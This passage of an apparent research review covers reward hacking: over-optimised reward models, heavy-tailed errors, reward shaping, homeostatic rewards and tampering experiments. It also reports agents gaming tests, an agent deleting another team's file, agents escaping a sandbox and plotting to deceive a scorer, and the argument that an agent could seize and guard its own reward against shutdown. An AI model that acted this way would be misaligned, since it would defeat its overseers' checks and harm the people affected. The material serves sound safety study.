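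Later researchers found the same pattern with other methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on human choices without a separate reward model, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that it over-optimises too, sometimes before completing one pass through the data. Developers can slow the problem by retraining the reward model on fresh feedback as the policy changes, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round brings a smaller gain.

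How far it is safe to optimise depends on how much data the reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. Once K is larger than log M, more optimisation brings no further benefit and risks doing harm. More data helps only slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the best possible gain by about 41%.

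### Rare responses with enormous scores

The KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. Kwa and colleagues show that it can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. This means that the chance of an error exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so extreme errors are rare but still common enough that the penalty can fail.

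Suppose ordinary responses score about 0, but one strange response has a score of 10⁶. The reference model writes it with probability 10⁻¹². A policy raises that probability to 0.001 and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score goes up by 0.001 × 10⁶ = 1,000, and the KL divergence is

0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats

With β = 1, the policy gains 1,000 points and loses 0.02 to the penalty, even though 999 of every 1,000 responses are no better than before. β would have to be about 50,000 for the penalty to prevent this.

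If the chance of a score above x falls as 1/x², similar gains are available at every scale. A score of 10⁹ then has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. Raising that probability to one in a million again adds 1,000 to the average, but now adds only 0.00003 nats of KL divergence. With a light tail such as e^(−x), a score of 10⁶ would be so improbable that raising its probability to 0.001 would add about 1,000 nats.

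Kwa and colleagues prove this in general. If the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any gain in average score and any KL divergence, however small, some policy achieves that gain without exceeding that divergence. They call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A policy trained with a fixed β would not necessarily end up there. In the example, it would do even better by writing the strange response every time, at a KL divergence of 27.6 nats. But developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a chosen value. Kwa and colleagues expect a policy trained this way to produce more extreme hacks and lower-quality responses, because once the average score is large, giving up quality reduces it less than hacking less often would.

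A ceiling removes this opportunity. If every response must score between 0 and 1, raising one response's probability to 0.001 increases the expected reward by at most 0.001. The change still adds 0.02 nats of KL divergence, so it can improve the training objective only if β is below about 0.05.

The ceiling has to apply to each response before averaging. If a designer caps the average score, a rare response with an enormous score can raise the average to the cap while the rest of the policy stays the same. Kwa and colleagues also warn against capping a score whose extreme values reflect real outcomes. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a bad loss from a ruinous one.

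Another remedy keeps the score and changes the penalty. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with Rényi divergence. KL is the average of the logarithm of π/π₀. Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average of π/π₀, so a few huge ratios affect it much more. For the strange response with a score of 10⁶, KL is 0.02 nats and Rényi divergence is 13.8. Rényi divergence is also 13.8 nats for the response with a score of 10⁹.

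A hard limit of 1 nat would rule out both changes, but a penalty with β = 1 would allow them because 13.8 is far less than 1,000. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the gain in average score, but their proof requires tails thinner than 1/x².

### Are real reward errors heavy-tailed?

The available measurements mostly suggest that reward scores aren't heavy-tailed, at least for ordinary text. Kwa and colleagues had a chat model write 16,000 short responses and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores roughly followed a normal distribution, which has light tails. The result was less clear for random strings of tokens.

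They also searched for text with an unusually high score. The best they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model. That is a smaller gain per nat than in the worked example, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

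Zhang and colleagues likewise describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test the effect of heavy tails, they raised the scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the sign. Quality, as judged by a stronger reward model, rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty but usually levelled off with a Rényi penalty. They also found heavier tails in unmodified scores when they trained a policy to attack a reward model directly. A score may therefore look safe on a model's usual responses and still have extreme values that optimisation later reaches.

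Light-tailed errors are not enough to make a reward model safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty makes true quality rise without limit if quality has no upper limit and the errors are both light-tailed and independent of it. Gao and colleagues saw the opposite, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in the reward models Gao's team used depended on quality.

Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly but makes large random errors on average ones. The highest scores will then go mostly to average responses that the model overrated by chance. Selecting for ever higher scores won't find ever better responses, even though none of the errors are heavy-tailed. A ceiling on the reward does not correct this kind of error.

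### When a few people happen to agree

Small amounts of data can also make the KL penalty ineffective. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues study a general objective in which the policy maximises the average of Ψ(q), minus a KL penalty with strength τ. Here q is the probability that people prefer the policy's response to another one, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both amount to choosing

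Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q))

This function has no upper limit. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to its value, slightly more than going from 50% to 90% does. The function is infinite at 100%, so the best policy never writes the losing response, whatever the value of τ.

A unanimous preference in the data may be due to chance. If 80% of people prefer response A and developers ask three of them, there is a 51% chance that all three choose A. A reward model rarely fits such data perfectly, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this imperfection helps keep ordinary RLHF close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

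Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses Ψ(q) = q, which cannot exceed 1. For each pair of responses, the training loss is

(h − 1/(2τ))²

where h measures how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the other. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the same reason for preferring it: the reward implied by DPO can overwhelm the KL term, while IPO's cannot. IPO is in effect a homeostatic objective, because overshooting the target for h increases the loss as much as falling short. With τ = 1, two responses that started out equally likely end up at 62% and 38%, even if everyone preferred the first. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on simple toy problems, so their results say little about how much it helps a large language model.

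### Compressing the score

Developers who already have a reward model can instead transform its score before using it to train the policy. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of doing this in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They concluded that the reward should have limits, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually.

The first principle has to do with PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return from the text written so far. PPO updates the policy according to how far the actual return differs from this prediction, and the critic learns by reducing its squared error. If the critic predicts a score of 5 and the reward model gives 25, the squared error is 400, and a few such responses can distort both the critic and the next policy update. If scores and predictions stay between 0 and 1, the squared error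 cannot exceed 1.

The second principle reflects where hacking tends to happen. Fu and colleagues found low scores fairly safe to optimise, while very high scores often went to bad responses. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), gives the policy

r_PAR = average of σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a response that the model wrote before reinforcement learning. They averaged over ten such reference responses per prompt, though one worked about as well. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the result is the reward model's own estimate of the probability that the new response beats the old one. It starts near 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest. A lead of one point raises it to 0.73, but going from a five-point lead to a six-point lead adds only 0.004.

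Fu and colleagues prove that if every reward is between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. They used γ = 0.999, which makes the limit a million, so the theorem guarantees very little. A simpler argument gives a stronger guarantee. The policy receives the score only once, at the end of a response, so under PAR the score can never add more than 1 to the return.

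In the main experiment, they trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO on about 33,000 examples. They then used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test prompts, to compare the trained model with the version before PPO, with the language model DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The win rates below are adjusted for response length, and 50% means no improvement. In the formulas, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores.

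| Method | Reward given to the policy | Limits | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | r | none | 0.10% | 2,008 |
| Meanstd | (r − μ)/s | none | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clip | r, cut off at μ − s and μ + s | move during training | 0.00% | 3,096 |
| LSC | log σ(r − a high reference score) | ceiling of 0, no floor | 47.56% | 1,556 |
| Minmax | (r − lowest so far)/(highest so far − lowest so far) | 0 and 1 | 66.98% | 1,159 |
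| PAR | average of σ(r − r_ref) | 0 and 1 | 70.81% | 1,207 |

The model trained on the unshaped reward score, which has no ceiling, lost almost every comparison with its earlier version. When one model trained this way was asked for presentation slides about computer chips in aerospace, its response began with "enchanting architectural mosaics".

Methods other than limiting the reward can also help. WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models and leaves the score uncapped, reached 60.67%.

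The gap between 0.10% and 70.81% also overstates the benefit of PAR for a developer who would stop training in time. Fu and colleagues measured both figures after a full pass through the data, when the unshaped policy had already collapsed. They report that PAR has only a limited effect on the best policy reached during training. Its main advantage is that the policy stays good for longer, which gives a developer more time to stop. During a second pass through the data, the policies trained with Minmax and WARM got worse, while the one trained with PAR held steady.

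### Why clipping failed

Clip always has a ceiling, yet it did no better than having none, probably because the ceiling moves. Early in training, the scores might have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts the ceiling at 1. If the policy raises the mean to 5 and the standard deviation to 2, the ceiling rises to 7. The policy can therefore raise the ceiling by writing responses with higher scores. The same response also earns different rewards at different times, which makes rewards harder for the critic to predict. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, but when Fu and colleagues tried fixed ceilings, a lower ceiling reduced hacking.

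Minmax also uses running statistics, and it did well. When the policy sets a new record score, that response's reward is still only 1, and each point of the original score then adds less reward than before. Meanstd rescales the scores too, but it divides by the standard deviation, which is normally much smaller than the full range, and sets no maximum.

Some of the benefit may come from the KL penalty. Fu and colleagues kept its coefficient at 0.005 in this comparison, so a method that shrinks the reward makes the penalty stronger by comparison. Under PAR, when a response has a six-point lead, another point of score adds only about 0.0016 to the reward. The penalty then has the same weight as a coefficient of about 3 would have on the unshaped score. In a separate test, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. Comparing the methods after each had moved equally far from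 the original model would show how much the shape of the reward matters by itself.

The ceiling and the penalty can also work together. For example, suppose a strange response has a reference probability of 10⁻¹² and gets the maximum PAR reward of 1. Writing it every time adds 27.6 nats of divergence, which is a penalty of 0.14 points at a coefficient of 0.005. If ordinary responses score 0.5, switching to the strange response adds 0.5 to the reward, which is more than the penalty, so the policy benefits from the hack. Once ordinary responses score 0.95, switching adds only 0.05, which is less than the penalty.

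### Why the effect was smaller under GRPO

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with the unshaped score again, using four base models and several training algorithms, this time with GPT-5-nano as the judge. PAR helped most with algorithms that have a critic. Under PPO, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero with the unshaped score but remained stable with PAR. Under A2C, a simpler algorithm that also has a critic, Gemma2-2B's win rate fell to 40% with the unshaped score and stayed near 74% with PAR.

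To check the judge, two of the authors rated 200 comparisons between PAR's responses and reference responses. Their ratings gave PAR win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Under GRPO, the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 68% to 52% with the unshaped score, but ended near 62% with PAR. Qwen3-4B did slightly better without PAR, at 84% compared with 81%.

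Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the missing critic, and the arithmetic of GRPO supports this. Suppose four responses in a group of five score 0 and the fifth scores a million. GRPO rescales the fifth score to 2 and the others to −0.5. The rescaled values would be the same if the fifth had scored 1 instead of a million. GRPO therefore already limits how much one extreme score can affect an update.

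The rescaling also cancels much of PAR's levelling off. If four responses earn 0.9975 and the fifth earns 0.9991, the rescaled values are again −0.5 and 2, so training still pushes the policy strongly towards the highest score. Dr. GRPO, a common variant, does not divide by the standard deviation, so both extreme scores and PAR's flat top would have more effect on training.

DPO also did well in these tests, reaching about 74% on Llama 3.1 8B, higher than GRPO with or without PAR. The theoretical problem that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identified in DPO did not prevent good results on this dataset.

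### A ceiling does not correct the ranking

The sigmoid always increases, so PAR ranks responses to the same prompt in the same order as the original score. Best-of-n sampling would therefore choose the same response with or without PAR, and the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured for best-of-n would not change. In reinforcement learning, PAR weakens the incentive to reach the highest scores, but the same responses still score highest.

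One of Fu and colleagues' examples shows such a mistake. A user asked a model to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas. The model, trained on the unshaped score, praised Caribbean beaches and resorts at length and never compared the prices. If the reward model scores this response higher than a short, accurate comparison, PAR does too.

PAR also keeps rewarding increases after the scores stop being reliable. Its ceiling is 1, but Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's estimated preference followed the judge's win rate only up to about 0.8. With a cap at 0.8, all responses above it would tie, and the KL penalty would then favour the ones the original model was more likely to write. That would help only if good ordinary responses also reached 0.8.

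Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests that transforming a reward score can only help so much. In their model, which resembles the one Marklund and colleagues used for their capability results, all policies that rely on the same comparisons have the same upper bound on true reward, however they turn those comparisons into a score. A ceiling can keep a policy from wasting the information about human preferences in the comparisons, but it cannot add any. Even a reward that is bounded from the start can rank bad answers above good ones. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO training raised the share of answers that an automatic checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

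## Do rewards that can be satisfied prevent reward hacking?

A sigmoid limits the reward a model can earn from each response, but not the total it can earn over many responses. Some researchers have designed rewards that run out once an agent has met its needs. Such a reward limits how much an agent can gain by cheating, but it doesn't reliably stop the cheating. In one set of experiments, agents exploited a reward of this kind even though they would have earned about twice as much by doing the task.

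### A reward that runs out

Animals drink less as their thirst goes away. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built a theory of reward on this idea. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as temperature or glucose, has a set point. An animal's drive measures how far it is from all its set points together:

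D = (|s₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of the first quantity, s₁ is its set point, and n and m are constants. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive. If n is 4, m is 2 and there is only one quantity, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. A meal that takes an animal from 10 units short to 5 earns 75 points, and a second meal of the same size earns 25. A third would take it 5 units past the set point and earn −25.

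The total reward has a ceiling because the rewards cancel. Suppose a robot should keep its battery at 80%, and its drive is the number of percentage points between the battery's charge and 80%.

| Step | Charge | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30 | |
| Charge | 70% | 10 | 20 |
| Work | 60% | 20 | −10 |
| Charge | 80% | 0 | 20 |
| Overcharge | 90% | 10 | −10 |

The rewards add up to 20, which is the starting drive of 30 minus the final drive of 10. This always happens, because every drive in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

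(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

The drive can't be negative, so the robot can never earn more than 30 points in total, however often it drains and recharges its battery. If its designer instead gave it a fixed 10 points for each recharge, the robot could earn 1,000 by plugging in and unplugging a hundred times.

Without discounting, only the first and last drives matter. The robot could let its battery run almost flat for hours and lose nothing, as long as it recharged before the end. Keramati and Gutkin prove that discounting fixes this. With a discount factor γ below 1, the return over an endless run is

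G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

An agent that maximises its return therefore reduces its drive early and keeps it as low as it can, but its return still cannot exceed D₀.

Under the formula, an agent with no other source of reward cannot have a future return above zero once its drive is zero, and its return will be below zero if its needs are going to grow again. If it could end the run at that point for a reward of 0, it would do at least as well by ending it as by continuing, much like the agents that lose a point at every step. A designer who wants it to continue has to also reward it for something else.

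### Saccharine and overeating

The ceiling on total reward holds only if the reward depends on the agent's real internal state. Keramati and Gutkin think that animals estimate the value of food from its taste and smell, because digestion is too slow for them to learn it directly. Saccharin tastes sweet but has no calories. If an animal is 10 units short of sugar, each sip of saccharin that tastes like 2 units earns it 2 points of reward but leaves it 10 units short. Until the animal learns that the taste is misleading, its rewards no longer cancel out and their total has no limit.

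They explain overeating in a similar way, by adding a constant T to the reward for very tasty food. After N meals the total is D₀ − D_N + NT, which can keep growing because the body keeps using up energy. In their simulation, an agent that started 50 units short and ate ordinary food settled at its set point, while an agent with tastier food of the same nutritional value settled above it. A designer who adds even a small fixed bonus to a homeostatic reward could cause the same problem.

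### A button that satisfies every need

Roland Pihlakas, who co-wrote *BioBlue*, and Joel Pyykkö have proposed bounded and homeostatic objectives as safer targets for AI, because such objectives reduce the incentive for extreme actions. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether a ceiling on the reward also prevents a standard learning algorithm from exploiting it.

The experiments used two small puzzles from a collection called MiniGrid. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Solving a puzzle earns up to 1 point, and faster solutions earn more. The agent sees a 7 × 7 patch of the grid and has seven actions, one of which normally does nothing.

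Metoyer added a homeostatic reward with three needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need starts an episode at 0.5 and grows at every step until it reaches 1. A new view reduces the first need by 0.1, while picking something up or operating a door resets the matching need to zero. The drive is the sum of the squares of the needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. No policy can earn more than 0.75 from this reward in an episode.

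In some runs, the action that normally does nothing became a tamper action that set all three needs to zero. An agent that used it on the first step got the full 0.75 at once. This is a form of wireheading, because the agent changes the inputs to its own reward instead of doing anything useful.

Metoyer trained agents with PPO on the sum of the task reward and the homeostatic reward. Each setting had 20 training runs with different random seeds, and the same seeds were used with and without the tamper action. A need left alone reached its maximum in 80 steps at the slow growth rate and 20 steps at the fast one. Metoyer also trained agents with and without advantage normalisation, a common part of PPO that rescales each batch of training signals to a standard spread. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training.

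| Puzzle | Growth of needs | Normalisation | Solved without tamper action | Solved with tamper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | slow | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | slow | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | fast | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | fast | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | slow | on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Over the four DoorKey settings, agents solved 71 of 80 runs without the tamper action and 2 of 80 with it.

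With slow growth and normalisation on, agents trained on the task reward alone solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the homeostatic reward raised this to 20, but adding both the reward and the tamper action lowered it to 1. In this setting, a reward that the agent could satisfy by tampering was worse than no extra reward. With normalisation off, agents trained on the task reward alone never solved DoorKey, so those runs can't show whether the tamper action made results worse than having no extra reward.

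### The best policy solves the puzzle

These agents could have earned more by solving the puzzles. A failed episode earns no task reward, so its total cannot exceed 0.75. Metoyer took 200 random layouts of each puzzle, found the shortest solution to each and calculated what it would earn. At every growth rate used in training, some solution beat 0.75 on every layout. In the settings with a tamper action, the best solutions found tampered once or twice before solving the puzzle, for a discounted return of at least 1.46.

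The trained agents in DoorKey earned a total reward of only about 0.7, almost all of it homeostatic. They usually picked up the key (in 73–92% of episodes) but rarely opened the door (14–17%), and most episodes ran nearly to the time limit. Their needs stayed low throughout.

These agents behaved almost at random rather than pressing the tamper button obsessively. An agent that picks among seven actions at random uses each one on 14% of steps. The trained agents used the tamper action on 6–10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19–27% when they grew fast. Metoyer concludes that PPO failed to learn the task, and that the agents only adjusted how often they pressed the button to how fast their needs grew.

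Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent acting at random would press the button about 91 times in a 640-step episode, which would keep its needs low and collect most of the 0.75. Further training could then improve the timing of the presses, and this frequent signal might keep the agent from learning from the rare reward for reaching the goal. Of the 80 DoorKey agents with a tamper action, 79 reached the goal at least once, but most of them did so by chance early in training and never learned to do it reliably.

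Ömer Veysel Çağatan and Xuandong Zhao (2026) found something similar in language models, according to Metoyer. In text versions of some well-known safety puzzles, reinforcement learning locked the models into locally rewarding strategies before they had discovered safer ones. Encouraging slightly more random behaviour had no effect, and encouraging much more made training unstable. In at least one of those puzzles, though, the exploit earned more reward than the intended behaviour, so that model had an incentive to cheat that Metoyer's agents lacked.

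### Charging for the button

With slow growth and normalisation on, Metoyer solved the problem by subtracting a small fixed penalty from the agent's reward each time it tampered by pressing the button.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

For a simplified version of the puzzle, Metoyer calculated that an ideal agent would stop pressing the button once the penalty for pressing it rose above about 0.011. The threshold is this low because tampering gains the agent only about 0.012.

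The penalties a random agent accumulates may also explain why a penalty of 0.01 per press was too low. An agent that presses the button on one step in seven loses a discounted total (γ = 0.99) of about 0.14 points at a penalty of 0.01 and 1.4 points at 0.1. Only the second loss exceeds 0.75, the most the button could earn. Metoyer had expected 0.1 to fail as well, predicting that only 3 of 20 runs would solve the puzzle.

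In this experiment, the program detected every press and penalized it. A designer can't penalize a method of tampering that nobody has thought of or that the software can't detect.

### Exploits without a button

Agents without the tamper action sometimes found another exploit. In DoorKey, they could repeatedly drop the key and pick it up, which reduced the same need each time. With normalisation on, none of the 20 agents did this persistently when needs grew slowly, but 9 of 20 did at the fast rate and 18 of 20 at a slightly faster one. It was a bad strategy because the other two needs rose to near their maximum. At the fastest rate tested, these agents finished with between −1.54 and −1.27 points of homeostatic reward per episode, while merely keeping all three needs steady would have given them 0.

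Agents could gain from the same trick when they received a fixed bonus for each event. With normalisation off, no agent with the homeostatic reward farmed the key, but all 20 agents with a fixed bonus did. They picked it up about 297 times per episode and earned about 77 points. In this comparison, the ceiling removed most of what an agent could gain from repetition, as its supporters would expect.

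In KeyCorridor, agents repeated pick-ups early in training but later stopped and solved the puzzle. Metoyer had predicted persistent farming there too, one of 9 hypotheses out of 23 that the results did not support. Another was that needs that grow back would help agents learn faster by creating urgency. Agents learned at least as fast when needs did not grow at all, so the benefit of the homeostatic reward probably came from rewarding agents once for each step towards the goal.

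Metoyer tested two small puzzles with one learning algorithm and almost always the same settings. A different amount of built-in randomness might have changed the results, since the failed agents acted almost randomly. Metoyer also calculated the returns from solving the puzzles after the experiments, and assumed an agent that can see the whole grid. These limitations don't weaken the main finding that a ceiling on an exploit's value did not stop a learner from getting stuck on it, but the experiments can't show how often this would happen in larger systems.

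### Securing a bounded reward

Tampering left Metoyer's agents worse off than they could have been, but it might benefit a more capable agent, even one whose reward has a ceiling. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, base this argument on an ambiguity in what rewards teach. Suppose people send an agent a large reward when they are satisfied with the state of the world. The agent could conclude that its goal is to satisfy them, or that its goal is for the reward to be sent. Both explanations fit everything it has seen, and no observation can refute the second. An agent that adopts the second has a reason to take control of the process that sends the reward.

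*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI agent could set its own reward. Reinforcement learning theory usually treats the source of reward as outside the agent's environment. In practice, the reward is a number in the memory of a computer, which is part of that environment. A capable agent could realise that every past success ended with a high number in that memory location, and that it could write the number there itself. The paper compares this to a bear that does tricks for fish as a cub, then grows up and realises that it can just take the fish.

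A ceiling on reward limits what an agent can gain from reward hacking, but the gain can still be worth having. Suppose an agent's reward cannot exceed 1 per step, it earns 0.8 on average by doing its job, and its discount factor γ is 0.99. Its expected return is 80. If it controlled its reward completely, it would get 100. If a failed attempt leaves it switched off with nothing, it will try to take control once its chance of success is above 80%.

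An agent with no ceiling on its reward would try to hack it even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success, because it could write a number into memory large enough to compensate for the odds. A ceiling makes the agent wait for a good opportunity. Bengio and colleagues expect a capable agent to wait anyway, and to hide its intentions until it has a workable plan.

An agent that succeeded would also have future rewards to protect. If people had a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping it at each step, its expected return would be about 91. Cutting that chance to 1 in 10,000 would raise the return to about 99. Like the agent guarding its hundred paperclips, it would always gain something from another precaution, though less each time. Bengio and colleagues argue that such an agent might try to control its own electricity supply and spare parts, and eventually much of the economy.

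A homeostatic reward reduces this incentive further for an agent that is already doing well. By the formula for G, an agent that always keeps its drive at a level d has a return of D₀ − d, so forcing its drive to zero would increase its return by only d. The incentive is therefore small if the agent can easily meet its needs by ordinary means, and larger if its designer gives it needs that are hard to meet.

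### Would a trained agent want the reward itself?

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the argument depends on its assumptions. In the University of Oxford's summary, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen asks whether researchers could design advanced agents that avoid those assumptions.

One common objection, which comes up in Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, is that trained models may not aim for reward at all. During training, an algorithm uses the reward to adjust the model's parameters. The model may never represent the reward as something to pursue, and it usually receives none after training. Bengio and colleagues reply that a trained agent still acts as if it were maximising the rewards it anticipates, even if they never come.

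The ambiguity that Cohen and colleagues describe shows that an agent could learn to value the reward itself, but not that it will. As long as neither can tamper with the reward, a network that learns to complete tasks gets just as much reward in training as one that learns to want a number in memory. The ambiguity alone doesn't determine which one training produces, because that depends on how the network generalises. Bengio and colleagues accept that an agent would need a detailed understanding of computers and machine learning to work out that an untried form of tampering would succeed.

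Some evidence suggests that models will tamper with their rewards when they get the chance. Bengio and colleagues cite Carson Denison and colleagues (2024), who found weak forms of reward tampering by language models in scenarios built to allow it. Metoyer cites David Africa and Hans Ting (2025), who found that language models inflated their own grades when those grades set their reward. These models could tamper just by answering with a higher grade, so they didn't need to understand the hardware.

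Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, argue that an agent's incentive to tamper depends on its design. An agent that judges every plan by its present reward function gains nothing by rewriting that function, because it doesn't use the new version to judge its plans. It could still get a falsely high reward by tampering with the function's inputs, as Metoyer's agents did, so designers need a separate remedy for that. Cohen and colleagues discuss several other possible solutions, including agents that care only about the near future, but have concerns about all of them.

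### Cheating to pass a test

Developers often train language models on programming and mathematics with a reward of 1 if an automatic check accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. An answer that passes cannot earn any more, but cheating can still raise the model's expected reward, which is the probability that the check accepts its answer.

A ceiling on the reward removes the incentive to cheat only when the model can already do the task almost perfectly. Suppose a program gets a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. If an honest attempt at a programming problem passes 60% of the time, and a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers passes 99% of the time, cheating gets 0.39 more reward on average. If the developer gives 0 to the cheats they catch, they would have to catch about 40% of them before cheating no longer got a higher average reward than honest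 attempts. On a harder problem that honest attempts solve only 5% of the time, the developer would have to catch about 95%.

GRPO rescales rewards within each group of attempts, so a rare cheat can have a large effect on training. If every honest attempt at a hard problem fails and only a cheat passes, training pushes the model strongly towards the cheat. The model in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* ended up this way, with nearly all of its answers accepted but very few correct.

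Cheating learned this way may also spread to other behaviour. Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

Models can also cheat on a pass/fail standard that appears only in their instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat offered limited protection, since 34% of agents still cheated afterward.

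The cheating carried over to a new problem with no teammates' work to copy. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Vaid did not train the models, so these results show how agents respond to a pass/fail standard and to each other, but not which training rewards produced the tendency to cheat.

### How often current agents cheat

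The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated across 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

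| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. Small differences between models mean little because the margins of error are large. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for these margins to explain.

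Gray Swan's test measures what agents do, not the rewards developers used to train them. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate of cheating and Gemini 3.8 Flash's high rate are therefore not evidence for or against a ceiling on reward. The differences could come from better checks during training, separate safety training or something else. The results do show that frequent cheating is not inevitable in capable agents.

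A low rate in these scenarios also doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Faisal describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

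Some cheating may also go unnoticed. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the results as lower bounds. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm each successful cheat its review tool found, but warns that the tool may have missed others. A developer who relies on a similar monitor to withhold reward from cheats could miss some too, and those would still earn the full reward.

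## Do language model agents keep increasing a quantity past the point of use?

A language model that runs a warehouse might keep ordering parts after it has enough. Training on a reward might have taught it to push scores upward wherever it finds them, or it might lose track of its target during a long job. Evidence that training makes some models pursue high scores is growing but mixed. The clearest examples of models increasing a quantity without stopping don't fit the first explanation well, because those models lost reward by doing it.

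### Why training on a reward need not produce an agent that pursues it

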